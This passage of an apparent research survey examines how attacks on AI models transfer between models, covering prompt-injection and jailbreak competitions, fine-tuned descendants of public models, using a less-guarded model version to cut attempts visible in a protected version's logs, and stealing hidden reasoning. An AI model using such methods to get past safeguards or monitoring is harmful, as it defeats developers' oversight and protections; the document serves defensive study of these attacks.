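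One defence, which combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one, ranked second on a leaderboard for resisting white-box attacks. Yet several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against much older defences. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary classifier made it vulnerable, because it resembled the ordinary surrogate models the attackers used.

### Why the calculation fits text poorly

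An attacker can change an image in steps as small as they like, for example by making a pixel very slightly redder. Text consists of separate tokens, and replacing one token with another is a large jump. The gradient at the old token may be a poor guide to the loss at the new one, and there may be no token in the direction the gradient indicates.

Two image classifiers receive the same grid of pixels, so their gradients have an angle θ between them. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and models from different developers often divide text into different tokens and use lists of different lengths. When they do, θ is undefined.

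Attackers can use gradients to choose tokens, but the resulting attack may depend closely on the exact system. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that shifts a model's internal activations while it reads text from outside sources. Russinovich optimized 8 strings of tokens on an undefended model, gpt-oss-20b, and 5 of them hijacked it. None of the 8 worked with the defence switched on, but such a small sample is compatible with a true success rate as high as 32%.

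Image attacks don't always transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and co-authors used gradients to make images that jailbroke open models that accept both pictures and text. The images worked on the models they were optimized for but almost never on others, even when two models had the same vision component or the same language model. Transfer was partly successful only between nearly identical models, such as successive checkpoints from one training run.

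*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, a 2025 follow-up by Gupta, Schaeffer and co-authors, proposed that attacks can transfer when they act through the input that models share, but that attacks acting through a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations happen to line up. On this account, the jailbreaking images worked more like direct edits to one language model's internal representations than like pictures.

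Most attacks people write against language-model agents don't use gradients. They rely on meaning and format, for example imitating a message from the user. The formula can't predict how often such attacks transfer, so researchers have to measure the transfer rate.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses.

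One attack template stayed the same across scenarios except for the harmful request. It worked in 45–58% of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 464 participants and 13 models. The participants hid instructions in emails, web pages or code that an agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

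The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two new ones. Their results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally beaten:

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every model |
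| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The reruns on the original model give a baseline for judging the transfer rates. An attack that works half the time on its original model would also work only half the time on an exact copy, so a transfer rate of 44–81% is very high. But only 44 attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.5, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

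### Comparing transfer with the base rate

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar asymmetry outside a competition. They wrote 630 injections in advance, tuned to no particular model, and placed them on copies of six popular websites. They tested all 630 on each of six models, counting an injection as successful if the agent clicked its button or link.

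The 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. For the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

The difference comes largely from how many injections worked on each model. Of the 80 that worked on GPT-5, 71 (88.8%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those same 71 make up 26.0% of the 273 that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

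A transfer rate is evidence of a connection between two models only if it exceeds the target's base rate, the share of all the attacks that work on the target. For the injections that worked on GPT-5, the comparison is:

| Target | Success with all 630 injections | Success with the 80 that worked on GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90.0% | 4.4 |
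| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 78.8% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 88.8% | 2.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 has nearly the highest transfer rate but the lowest ratio, because many injections work on it anyway. Unlike the transfer rate, the ratio is the same in both directions. GPT-5's base rate is 12.7%, and DeepSeek-R1's injections worked on GPT-5 in 26.0% of cases, which is also a ratio of 2.0.

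The reverse direction matters more to an attacker targeting the robust model. Someone who tried these injections on GPT-5 at random would need about eight attempts per success. Trying them on DeepSeek-R1 first and keeping only those that worked would reduce this to about four attempts on GPT-5. Using Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead would reduce it to fewer than two.

Mutual information shows a similar pattern. There are 0.55 bits of uncertainty about whether a random injection will work on GPT-5. Testing it on Claude Sonnet 3.7 removes 0.25 of those bits, and testing it on DeepSeek-R1 removes 0.09. Testing on a source model can therefore save an attacker many queries to the target, even if the two models come from different companies.

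### Strong attacks, easy cases and reused ideas

Attacks that beat a strong model can transfer to a weaker one simply because they are strong, even if the models have no particular weakness in common. Suppose that attacks differ only in strength and that each model fails against every attack above a certain level. Every attack that beats the stronger model would then beat the weaker one. In TRAP, this would produce a transfer rate of 100% from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and 29% (80 out of 273) in the other direction. The actual rates were 88.8% and 26.0%, so differences in strength account for most of the asymmetry.

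An attack can also look strong because its setting was easy. Korgul and colleagues alternated between buttons and hyperlinks from task to task, and buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. If half of all the injections used buttons, the agents' tendency to click buttons would by itself raise the number of injections expected to succeed on both models from 35 to about 47. The ratio of actual to expected shared successes would then fall from 2.0 to 1.5.

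The second competition has a similar problem. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios but beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attacks that beat Opus may come mostly from scenarios that are easy on every model, which would raise their transfer rates. A fairer comparison would use attacks from the same scenarios for every source model.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see an attack succeed on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the transfer rates. The largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63 texts, all from one participant, and they worked on nine models. When the researchers took a version that had worked on one of these models and tried it on another, the participant might already have checked that it worked there.

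Models that weren't in the competition avoid this problem, because nobody could have tuned an attack to them. Of the 2,679 attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two new models, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attacks therefore transfer even when participants haven't tuned them to the target model, but the rates among the original 13 models probably overstate how often this happens.

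### A low transfer rate with a large overlap

Attacks that succeed on one model can also fail in most trials on another. Russinovich took attacks from LLMail-Inject, an earlier public challenge to hijack an email assistant. The 461,640 submissions included 2,018 distinct texts that had fully succeeded against the challenge's defences. He replayed these texts, without his own defence in place, on two models that the attackers had never targeted. They succeeded in 128 of 2,052 trials on gpt-oss-20b (6.2%) and 117 of 1,537 on Qwen3-30B (7.6%).

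Transfer was also limited between the challenge's own two models. When a team sent the second model a text that had worked against the first, the attack succeeded in 44 of 307 cases (14.3%). This rate covers only the texts that teams chose to resubmit.

The target's prompt explains part of the failure. It warned the challenge's email assistant not to obey instructions inside emails. When Russinovich removed these warnings for a sample of 256 trials, the success rate on gpt-oss-20b rose from 7.0% to 25.4%. A transfer rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and may not apply to another product that uses the same model.

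Yet the texts that worked on one of the two new models mostly worked on the other. In the 1,537 trials that Russinovich ran on both models, 62 texts worked on both, when only 8 would be expected to by chance. A text that worked on gpt-oss-20b had a 59% chance of working on Qwen3-30B, nearly eight times the base rate for Qwen3-30B. This ratio is much higher than TRAP's, even though the original attacks hardly transferred.

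Between 90% and 97% of the successes on the two models came from attacks that forged a tool call or parts of a conversation. Attacks that disguised their text to evade a detector succeeded only about 0.4% of the time. The disguise had helped against the challenge's detectors, but the new targets had none. An attack can thus combine a part that exploits a weakness many models share with a part that works only against one defence.

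### Reusing a trained attacker

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reused a trained attacker across models, rather than a single text. They trained a small language model to write injections and rewarded it whenever one succeeded. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, no injection succeeded, so it had no rewards to learn from. They then trained it against GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra in turn, so that it could already succeed occasionally against each new model. After this training, it succeeded against Terra within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases.

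Without further training, the attacker also worked against six models it had never encountered. The share of test cases in which it succeeded within ten attempts ranged from 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash to 95.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash, and was 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna. Before training, the same small model had a success rate of zero on five of the six and 0.2% on the other.

This is stronger evidence than the competitions provide, because it includes a baseline for each target and nobody had tuned the attacks to the new models. The attacker also writes new text for each case, so its skill at writing attacks transferred. A target's owner would see at most ten attempts per case, since all the training took place on other models.

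The experiment doesn't show how much training on Terra contributed, because Yin and colleagues compared the fully trained attacker only with the untrained one and a standard fixed attack on the six new models. An attacker that had stopped at Luna might have done nearly as well. The choice of source model can matter a great deal, though. When the researchers started with GPT-4o-mini and then trained the attacker on Luna, it beat Luna in 1.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% when they started with GPT-5-nano.

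### Do attacks transfer better within a family?

In the first competition, attacks transferred best between models from the same developer, as might be expected, since such models may share training data and methods. Yin and colleagues report a result consistent with this pattern. After extra training on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, their attacker's success rate on the newer Muse-Spark-1.3 rose from 22.0% to 73.9%. But the extra training might have made the attacker better against every model, and they report no comparison with an unrelated one.

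Other results fit the family explanation less well. In TRAP, injections that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 transferred better to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 than to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, even though Claude had the lower base rate of attack success. In the second competition, among attacks that had beaten another model, only those that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. This could be a family effect, but attacks that had beaten Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same family, did not. Sonnet was more robust than Haiku, so the strength of the attacks needed to beat it explains the difference at least as well as family does.

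Attacks plausibly transfer more often between related models, especially successive versions of the same model. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare related models with unrelated ones that have the same base rate of successful attacks. Models that share a brand don't necessarily have a common origin.

### Common weakness or leaked information

When an attack transfers from one model to another, the first model's replies have helped the attacker, but they may not have revealed anything confidential about the second. Korgul and colleagues wrote their injections before querying any model. Testing those injections on DeepSeek-R1 would only help an attacker decide which to try first on GPT-5. The attacker could get the same help from many other models or from a published list of attacks that work.

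A leaked secret, such as a filter's threshold, helps an attacker only against systems that share it, and only until their developers change it. A developer can't simply replace a model's tendency to mistake a forged message for a real one, and has to retrain the model or restrict what it can do.

A third model, with the same base rate as the target but no connection to the source, can help tell these two explanations apart. If the source's attacks work equally well on the target and the third model, the cause is likely a weakness common to many models, and cutting off access to the source would do little to protect the target. If they work much better on the target, the source and target probably share something more specific, such as a filter or training data. None of the agent studies here included a pair of models known to share a secret, so their transfer rates measure common weaknesses,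 not how often one model leaks another's secrets.

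## Models with a common origin

If a developer built one model from another, or both from the same materials, the models can share more than similar mistakes. An attacker who can inspect one then has part of the white-box access that the other's owner meant to withhold.

How much querying one model helps an attack on another depends on what the models share. If they share early layers, which turn an input into the internal representation that later layers use, an attacker with a copy of those layers can calculate how the target will represent any input. A shared tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, shows which pieces of text the target treats as single units. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and models with the same safety training tend to fail to refuse the same harmful requests. A provider may also let related models decrypt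 one another's reasoning, as the replay attacks showed.

### A private model built from a public one

Many companies fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, attacked image classifiers made this way. In the simplest arrangement, the company copies every layer of the public model except the last and trains only a new final layer.

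The final layer receives only what the copied layers pass on. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of one person until the copied layers represent it exactly as they represent a photograph of another. The final layer then can't tell the two apart, whatever the company trained it to do. If T_K(x) is the parent's representation of image x at layer K, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

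minimize D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

Here x_s is the original image, x_t is an image of the person to be imitated, D is the distance between representations, d is the visible change and P is the largest change allowed. The attacker does all of this work on the parent and sends the private model a single image.

| Private model's task | Layers left unchanged | Success in forcing a chosen label | Success in forcing any wrong label |
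|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The four tasks differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the unchanged layers. The 100% for irises also means little, because almost any small disturbance made that classifier fail. Wang and colleagues ran a more informative test on the face classifier alone. When they matched the representation at layer 13 or later, they forced the chosen label more than 88% of the time, but at layer 10 the rate fell to 1.2%.

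A company can protect itself by retraining more layers, but it needs enough data to keep the model accurate. With 50 training images per person, a face classifier was right 19.1% of the time with two extra layers retrained, compared with 97.69% with only the last layer retrained.

#### Identifying the parent

The attacker first has to know which parent the company used. Wang and colleagues worked this out from the formula for the private model's scores,

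S(x) = W · T(x) + b

where T(x) is the output of the copied layers, and W and b are the weights and fixed offsets of the final layer. For each candidate parent, they made images that its layers turn into nearly all zeros. If the company used that parent, the first term almost disappears and leaves b, whose values turned out to be nearly equal. With any other parent, the scores are as uneven as usual.

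The method measures unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal. Across seven private models, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right parent and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The method uses ten images per candidate, so checking all seven takes 70 queries. It works only if the target returns scores, the list of candidates includes the real parent, and the company retrained only the last layer.

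Ordinary attacks altered images to make the parent give a wrong label. Fewer than 0.3% of these images also fooled a private model, because the private models had different labels and a different final layer. The inherited weakness was in the copied layers, so an attack had to target them directly. *Headless Horseman* (2020) later did this without any information about the victim's final layer and lowered an image classifier's accuracy by over 40%.

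#### Language models

A fine-tuned chatbot usually keeps its parent's whole network, including the part that chooses the next token, so an ordinary attack on the parent has a better chance of also working on the chatbot. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight public chat models on five collections of general, programming and mathematical tasks. The attacker had the parent's weights but could not query the fine-tuned models. An attack counted as a success only if it jailbroke both the parent and the fine-tuned model.

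A standard gradient-based attack developed on the parent succeeded against the fine-tuned model on 9% to 40% of harmful requests, depending on the parent. With white-box access to the fine-tuned model, the same attack succeeded on 30% to 70%. In each family, the attack developed on the parent succeeded between a third and just over half as often as the one developed on the fine-tuned model.

Tan and colleagues then improved the attack. They fine-tuned several models of their own from the same parent and found patterns in the parent's internal activity that predicted, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would still work after fine-tuning. Searching for prompts that produced those patterns raised the average success rate to between 63% and 89%. The rate was 52% to 64% for two parents with 70 billion parameters, but for these the researchers used a kind of fine-tuning that requires less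 computation because it leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

Common origin explains only part of the high success rates. Jailbreaks developed on one parent often worked more than 60% of the time on models fine-tuned from a different parent. Using the target's own parent usually gave the best result, though jailbreaks developed on Qwen-7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. The improved attack succeeded more often on DeepSeek's descendants than on any other family's, so this exception may be another case of the base-rate problem. The 63–89% range describes what an attacker can achieve with the parent's weights, while the effect of shared ancestry is the smaller difference between using the target's own parent and using a different one.

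Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that jailbreaks developed on open models don't work consistently on proprietary ones because they overfit the source model's weights. This would explain the difference, since light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to the parent's and an overfitted jailbreak could still work. Overfitting would also explain why retraining every layer protected the flower classifier, which had learned a very different task from its parent's, but not the chatbots.

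Tan and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the parent model. This is often realistic, because companies announce which model they built on, and Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires products to display a notice if they use the model.

They also propose a defence in which the company secretly reorders and rescales the parent's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. In four model families, this reduced the success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. The size of the drop is surprising, because a parent that gives the same answers is still vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, so the protection must arise during fine-tuning. Reordering alone shouldn't affect fine-tuning, since ordinary training doesn't depend on the order of a network's units. Rescaling can, because it changes how much each training step alters the model. Testing the two separately would show whether the secret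 reordering adds any protection.

### An open model beside a closed one

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models but kept those of GPT-5 private. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, discloses some of what the two models share with closed ones. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and OpenAI screened the models' training data with filters it had made for GPT-4o. The card gives little detail about the data beyond its size and its focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

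Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, looked for information about that data in the model's weights. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and the overall magnitude of those numbers depends partly on training. Of GPT-oss's roughly 200,000 tokens, about 936 had very small magnitudes, probably because they never occurred in the training data. Many of the non-English tokens with the largest magnitudes were phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

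Finke then tested closed models. He took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest values and asked GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models to translate each one and name its language, four times per token. A model receives a token as a single unit and can't see the characters in it, so a correct translation suggests the token appeared in training. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the tokens and wrong all four times for 19. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

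This is good evidence that GPT-5's training data contained some of the phrases, but it doesn't show where they came from. Models recognized a phrase more often if it had more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (rank correlation 0.448). Finke found such phrases there in spam and in lists of terms that content filters block. GPT-5 could have learned them from those lists without training on any adult website.

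One reader objected that the size of a token's values reflects many things besides how often the token appeared in training. The objection weakens the conclusions about gpt-oss more than the test of GPT-5, because the test used the values only to choose tokens.

Finke used the open weights mainly to choose which tokens to test. The tokenizer was already public, and the evidence about GPT-5 came from querying GPT-5 itself. Testing 50 tokens four times each takes 200 queries per model, compared with roughly 800,000 for the whole vocabulary, although part of the reduction came from considering only Chinese tokens. Finke reports no comparison with tokens whose values were average, so it is unclear how well gpt-oss's weights predict which tokens GPT-5 will recognize.

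The gpt-oss weights also helped him find an input that makes GPT-5 malfunction. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The error is harmless, and it doesn't show that jailbreaks developed on gpt-oss work on GPT-5.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic has described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one model offered with two levels of safeguards. Anything an attacker learns about a shared underlying model from one version should apply to the other, apart from differences caused by the safeguards.

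The less protected version would also help an attacker tell the model's refusals from the guardrail's, which is difficult with a single product. If one version answers a message and the other blocks it, the extra safeguards are probably responsible for the block.

Suppose the model complies with 1 in 50 disguised harmful requests, and the extra guardrail independently allows 1 in 20. An attacker who can query only the protected version needs about 1,000 attempts per success. An attacker who can query both versions can test requests on the less protected one first and send the protected one only those the model complies with, about 20 per success. The total number of queries hardly changes, but the protected version's logs contain only 2% as many attempts.

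This is an inference from how the arrangement works. No published experiment seems to have measured how much access to one such version helps an attack on the other. The risk also depends on who can use the less protected version. If the provider vets its customers, an attacker has to pass the vetting or take over a customer's account.

### Old versions that remain available

Developers often keep an old version of a model available after releasing a corrected one, because customers have built products on the old version. An attacker who only wants harmful output can then use the old version. It is also closely related to the new version, so an attacker can practise on it before attacking a product that runs the new one.

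Comparing the old version of a model with the new one can also reveal what the developer corrected. Attackers do this with ordinary software, comparing a program before and after a security update to find the flaw it fixed. With a model, they could send the same messages to both versions and study those that get different replies. No study discussed here has tested this on language models.

Some indirect evidence suggests that attacks prepared on an old version of a model would still work after a correction. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, the company added harmful requests and suitable refusals to its fine-tuning data, much as a developer might when correcting a model. Jailbreaks developed on the unmodified parent still succeeded 52–75% of the time, compared with 67–89% without the added refusals. A developer who knew the particular attack could train against it, so a real correction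 might work better. In the agent competition described earlier, attacks collected against older models worked much less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on its predecessor.

Developers can't recall a model whose weights they have published. Even if they release a corrected version, private models fine-tuned from the old one keep the old weights until their owners rebuild them. An attacker may be able to tell which private models still use the old release. Wang and colleagues' method distinguished models built from two releases of Google's InceptionV3 classifier. The Gini coefficient was below 0.075 for the right release and above 0.751 for the wrong one.

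### Altering the public version to mislead attackers

A defender who has to expose a related model might try to make it less useful for preparing attacks. *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2020) proposes this for image classifiers. It describes a hypothetical company that uses a classifier in a critical system, where attackers can't reach it, and also wants to put it in consumer products.

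The consumer version consists of the hidden classifier M with a small extra network P in front of it, so its answer to image x is M(P(x)). The designers train only P, using M's answers instead of labelled data. The public version should give ordinary images the same labels as M, while images altered to fool it should not fool M. The training minimizes

−λ · (h_α − h_β) + max(0, h_γ − h_α)

where h is the public version's score for a label, α and β are the hidden classifier's first and second choices, and γ is the public version's best-scoring label other than α. (The paper calls γ the public version's second choice, but that would remove the penalty whenever α itself came second.) The first term widens the gap between α and β, the second keeps α in first place, and λ sets the balance.

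Suppose the hidden classifier labels an image as a 3, with 8 as the next most likely digit. The easiest way to fool it is probably to make the 3 look more like an 8. The public version has learned to rate 8 far below 3, so an attack on it will tend to change other features, which may have less effect on the hidden classifier's output.

Bernhard and colleagues compared this with other ways of adding a front network, such as training it simply to imitate M. The table shows how often the hidden classifier still gave the correct label under the most effective transfer attacks they tried:

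| Images | Largest change, as a share of the brightness range | Best comparison network | Luring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3% | 41% | 81% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8% | 6% | 48% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 2% | 49% | 58% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 4% | 13% | 18% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 1.6% | 23% | 40% |

The defence worked well on house numbers but added little on CIFAR10. The ImageNet classifier was right 71.3% of the time on unaltered images, so the attack still lowered its accuracy by over 30 points. The public version's accuracy on ordinary images was 2–4% lower than the hidden classifier's. The strongest attacks reduced the public version's accuracy on altered images almost to zero, so the design leaves consumers exposed while protecting the critical system.

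It also depends on nobody gaining access to the hidden classifier. An attacker who could query M, even for labels alone, could develop an attack on it directly. And because the public version contains M, anyone who extracted the public version's weights from a consumer device could remove P and have white-box access to M. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest instead publishing a separately built model that does not contain M, but leave that for future work.

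They argue that an attacker who knows about the luring gains nothing, because reversing its effect would take prohibitive effort. But the attacker may not need to reverse it. The public version gives ordinary images almost the same labels as M, so an attacker could use those labels to train a surrogate without P. Attacks developed on the surrogate might then transfer to M as they would from any other imitation. The attacks in the table all targeted the public version, so they don't show how well the defence would work against attacks developed on such a surrogate.

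## Reducing what one model reveals about another

A company can't stop attackers from querying other models, but it can try to limit how much those queries help against its own. It can put less information in each reply, use different defences for different models, look for probing spread over many accounts, or keep quiet about how its defences work.

### Giving less in each reply

Operators can make a model return labels without scores and word every refusal the same way. Both changes are easy to make, and hiding scores slows attacks. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, attackers who saw only the answers needed about ten times as many queries as those who also saw the scores. Uniform wording helps less by itself, because Hackett and Garraghan's method also identifies guardrails from response times and web traffic. Neither change helps much if another service holds the same secret and still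 returns the scores.

Hiding a model's reasoning removes far more text from the reply. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether a competitor could manage without it. Their method uses a source model that displays its reasoning:

1. The attacker puts 10,000 questions to the source and has another model summarize the reasoning behind each answer.
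2. They train an "inversion model" to write out the source's reasoning from the question, summary and answer.
3. They put 10,000 other questions to the target, and the inversion model writes plausible reasoning to fit each reply.
4. They train a student model on this rebuilt reasoning and the target's answers.

The target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The sources were DeepSeek-R1 and a much weaker model distilled from it. The table shows how a student, Qwen2.5-7B, then scored on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on a mixture of physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench):

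| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| Target's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Target's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Weak source's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Rebuilt reasoning, weak source | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Rebuilt reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 as source | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% |

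Training directly on the summaries severely degraded the student's performance, but the summaries were useful after the inversion model expanded them. Also withholding the summaries made only a small difference. The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28.

Compared with a student given no further training, the gains with the weak source were only 2.0 and 3.3 points. With DeepSeek-R1, the gain on JEEBench was 15.4 points, but training on R1's own reasoning gave the same gain without any queries to GPT-5.4 mini. On a programming test, students trained on rebuilt reasoning never beat the student with no further training. Zhang and colleagues note that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect the method to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the attacker can read. Companies worry most about that situation, and only the weak-source results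 come close to it.

Hiding reasoning protects private details better than it protects skills. By the data-processing inequality, rebuilt reasoning can't contain more information about the target's hidden text than the answer and summary did, so the inversion model can't recover a password that appears in neither. But a student model can learn a skill from any sound reasoning that reaches the right answer, even if it differs from the target's.

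### Further training after distillation

Researchers usually test a defence against distillation by measuring the student right after it learns from the target. A real competitor would probably then train the student further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and becomes more likely to use the approaches that succeeded.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, which is why Yin and colleagues' attacker learned nothing when they first trained it against GPT-5.6-Terra. Distillation can supply them. If a student solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

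1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose distillation raises a student model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from zero to 2%. That is a small change in accuracy, but the student now has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and later training can reinforce that success. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should measure what a student can solve in many attempts.

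Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a defence called antidistillation sampling. The defended model chooses its words so that its reasoning makes poor training material, which also makes the model itself less accurate. In the table, light alteration reduced the defended model's accuracy by 10% of its original value and heavier alteration by 30%. The scores are averages over three sets of mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning (RL):

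| Reasoning the student trained on | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Lightly altered | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| More heavily altered | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

Reinforcement learning erased the defence's effect on the Qwen student. But it also erased nearly all the benefit of training on the unaltered reasoning, so there was almost no benefit left for the defence to prevent. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning undoes the defence on Minerva, one of the harder problem sets. Distillation still added about 2.5 points there after reinforcement learning, and the altered reasoning worked as well as the unaltered.

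The Llama student gives the opposite result. The gap between unaltered and lightly altered reasoning grew from 1.4 points to 5.6, and students trained on altered reasoning did worse than one that had not been distilled. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may just have had a worse teacher. That would still protect the company, but its product would be less accurate. Their title therefore overstates the experimental results, at least for this defence.

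The researchers also tested the defence that companies use in practice, showing customers only a summary of the reasoning. They collected answers and summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and had a small Llama model expand them into full reasoning without training it for the task. After reinforcement learning, student models that had learned from the expanded text did about as well on hard mathematics problems as those that had learned from the true reasoning. (The researchers obtained the true reasoning of the Claude and GPT models with the replay attack, which still worked through Microsoft's Azure cloud.) In a control experiment, text that the Llama model wrote without summaries gave no benefit on these problems, so the useful information came from the summaries.

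However, the hidden reasoning was short. Sonnet's had a median length of 175 tokens on these questions, so its summaries may have had little to leave out. A summary of reasoning that runs to many thousands of tokens might omit more of what a student needs. The experiments also covered only mathematics and students with at most 3 billion parameters.

A company could go further and remove steps from the answer itself, but this would also affect a mathematician who wants a complete proof, because the request is the same as one from a competitor collecting training data. Restrictions on one subject are easier to justify. Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity requests, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that these refusals foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills.

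### Different keys and different filters

A key is a random number, so giving each model its own requires almost nothing beyond keeping track of them. Separate thresholds also add little overhead. Where the defence allows it, using fresh randomness for each query avoids the need for a lasting secret.

A guardrail takes more work to vary because it learns its rules from data. A second one needs its own training, testing and updates, and preferably different data and a different starting model. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that filters Anthropic tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 23.7% to the computing needed for replies and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. This overhead applies whether a product's filter is unique or shared, so using different filters mainly adds development work, unless the company runs two filters on the same message.

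Separate training doesn't guarantee separate mistakes. Suppose filters A and B each miss a fraction p of harmful messages, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then

P(B misses | A misses) = p + ρ(1 − p)

If p = 0.05 and the filters' mistakes are independent, a message that passes A has a 5% chance of also passing B. If ρ is 0.3, the chance is 33.5%. Filters from different companies could easily have correlated mistakes if both companies trained them on the same public collections of jailbreaks. The guardrail studies described earlier don't report ρ, so a buyer can't look it up.

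There is some evidence from image classifiers. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, gathered 181 of them, 89 with defences against altered images, and tested nine existing attacks that use a surrogate to alter images. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the target's error rate on average:

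| Images and target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, undefended target | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR10, defended target | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended target | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended target | 1.7 | 4.0 |

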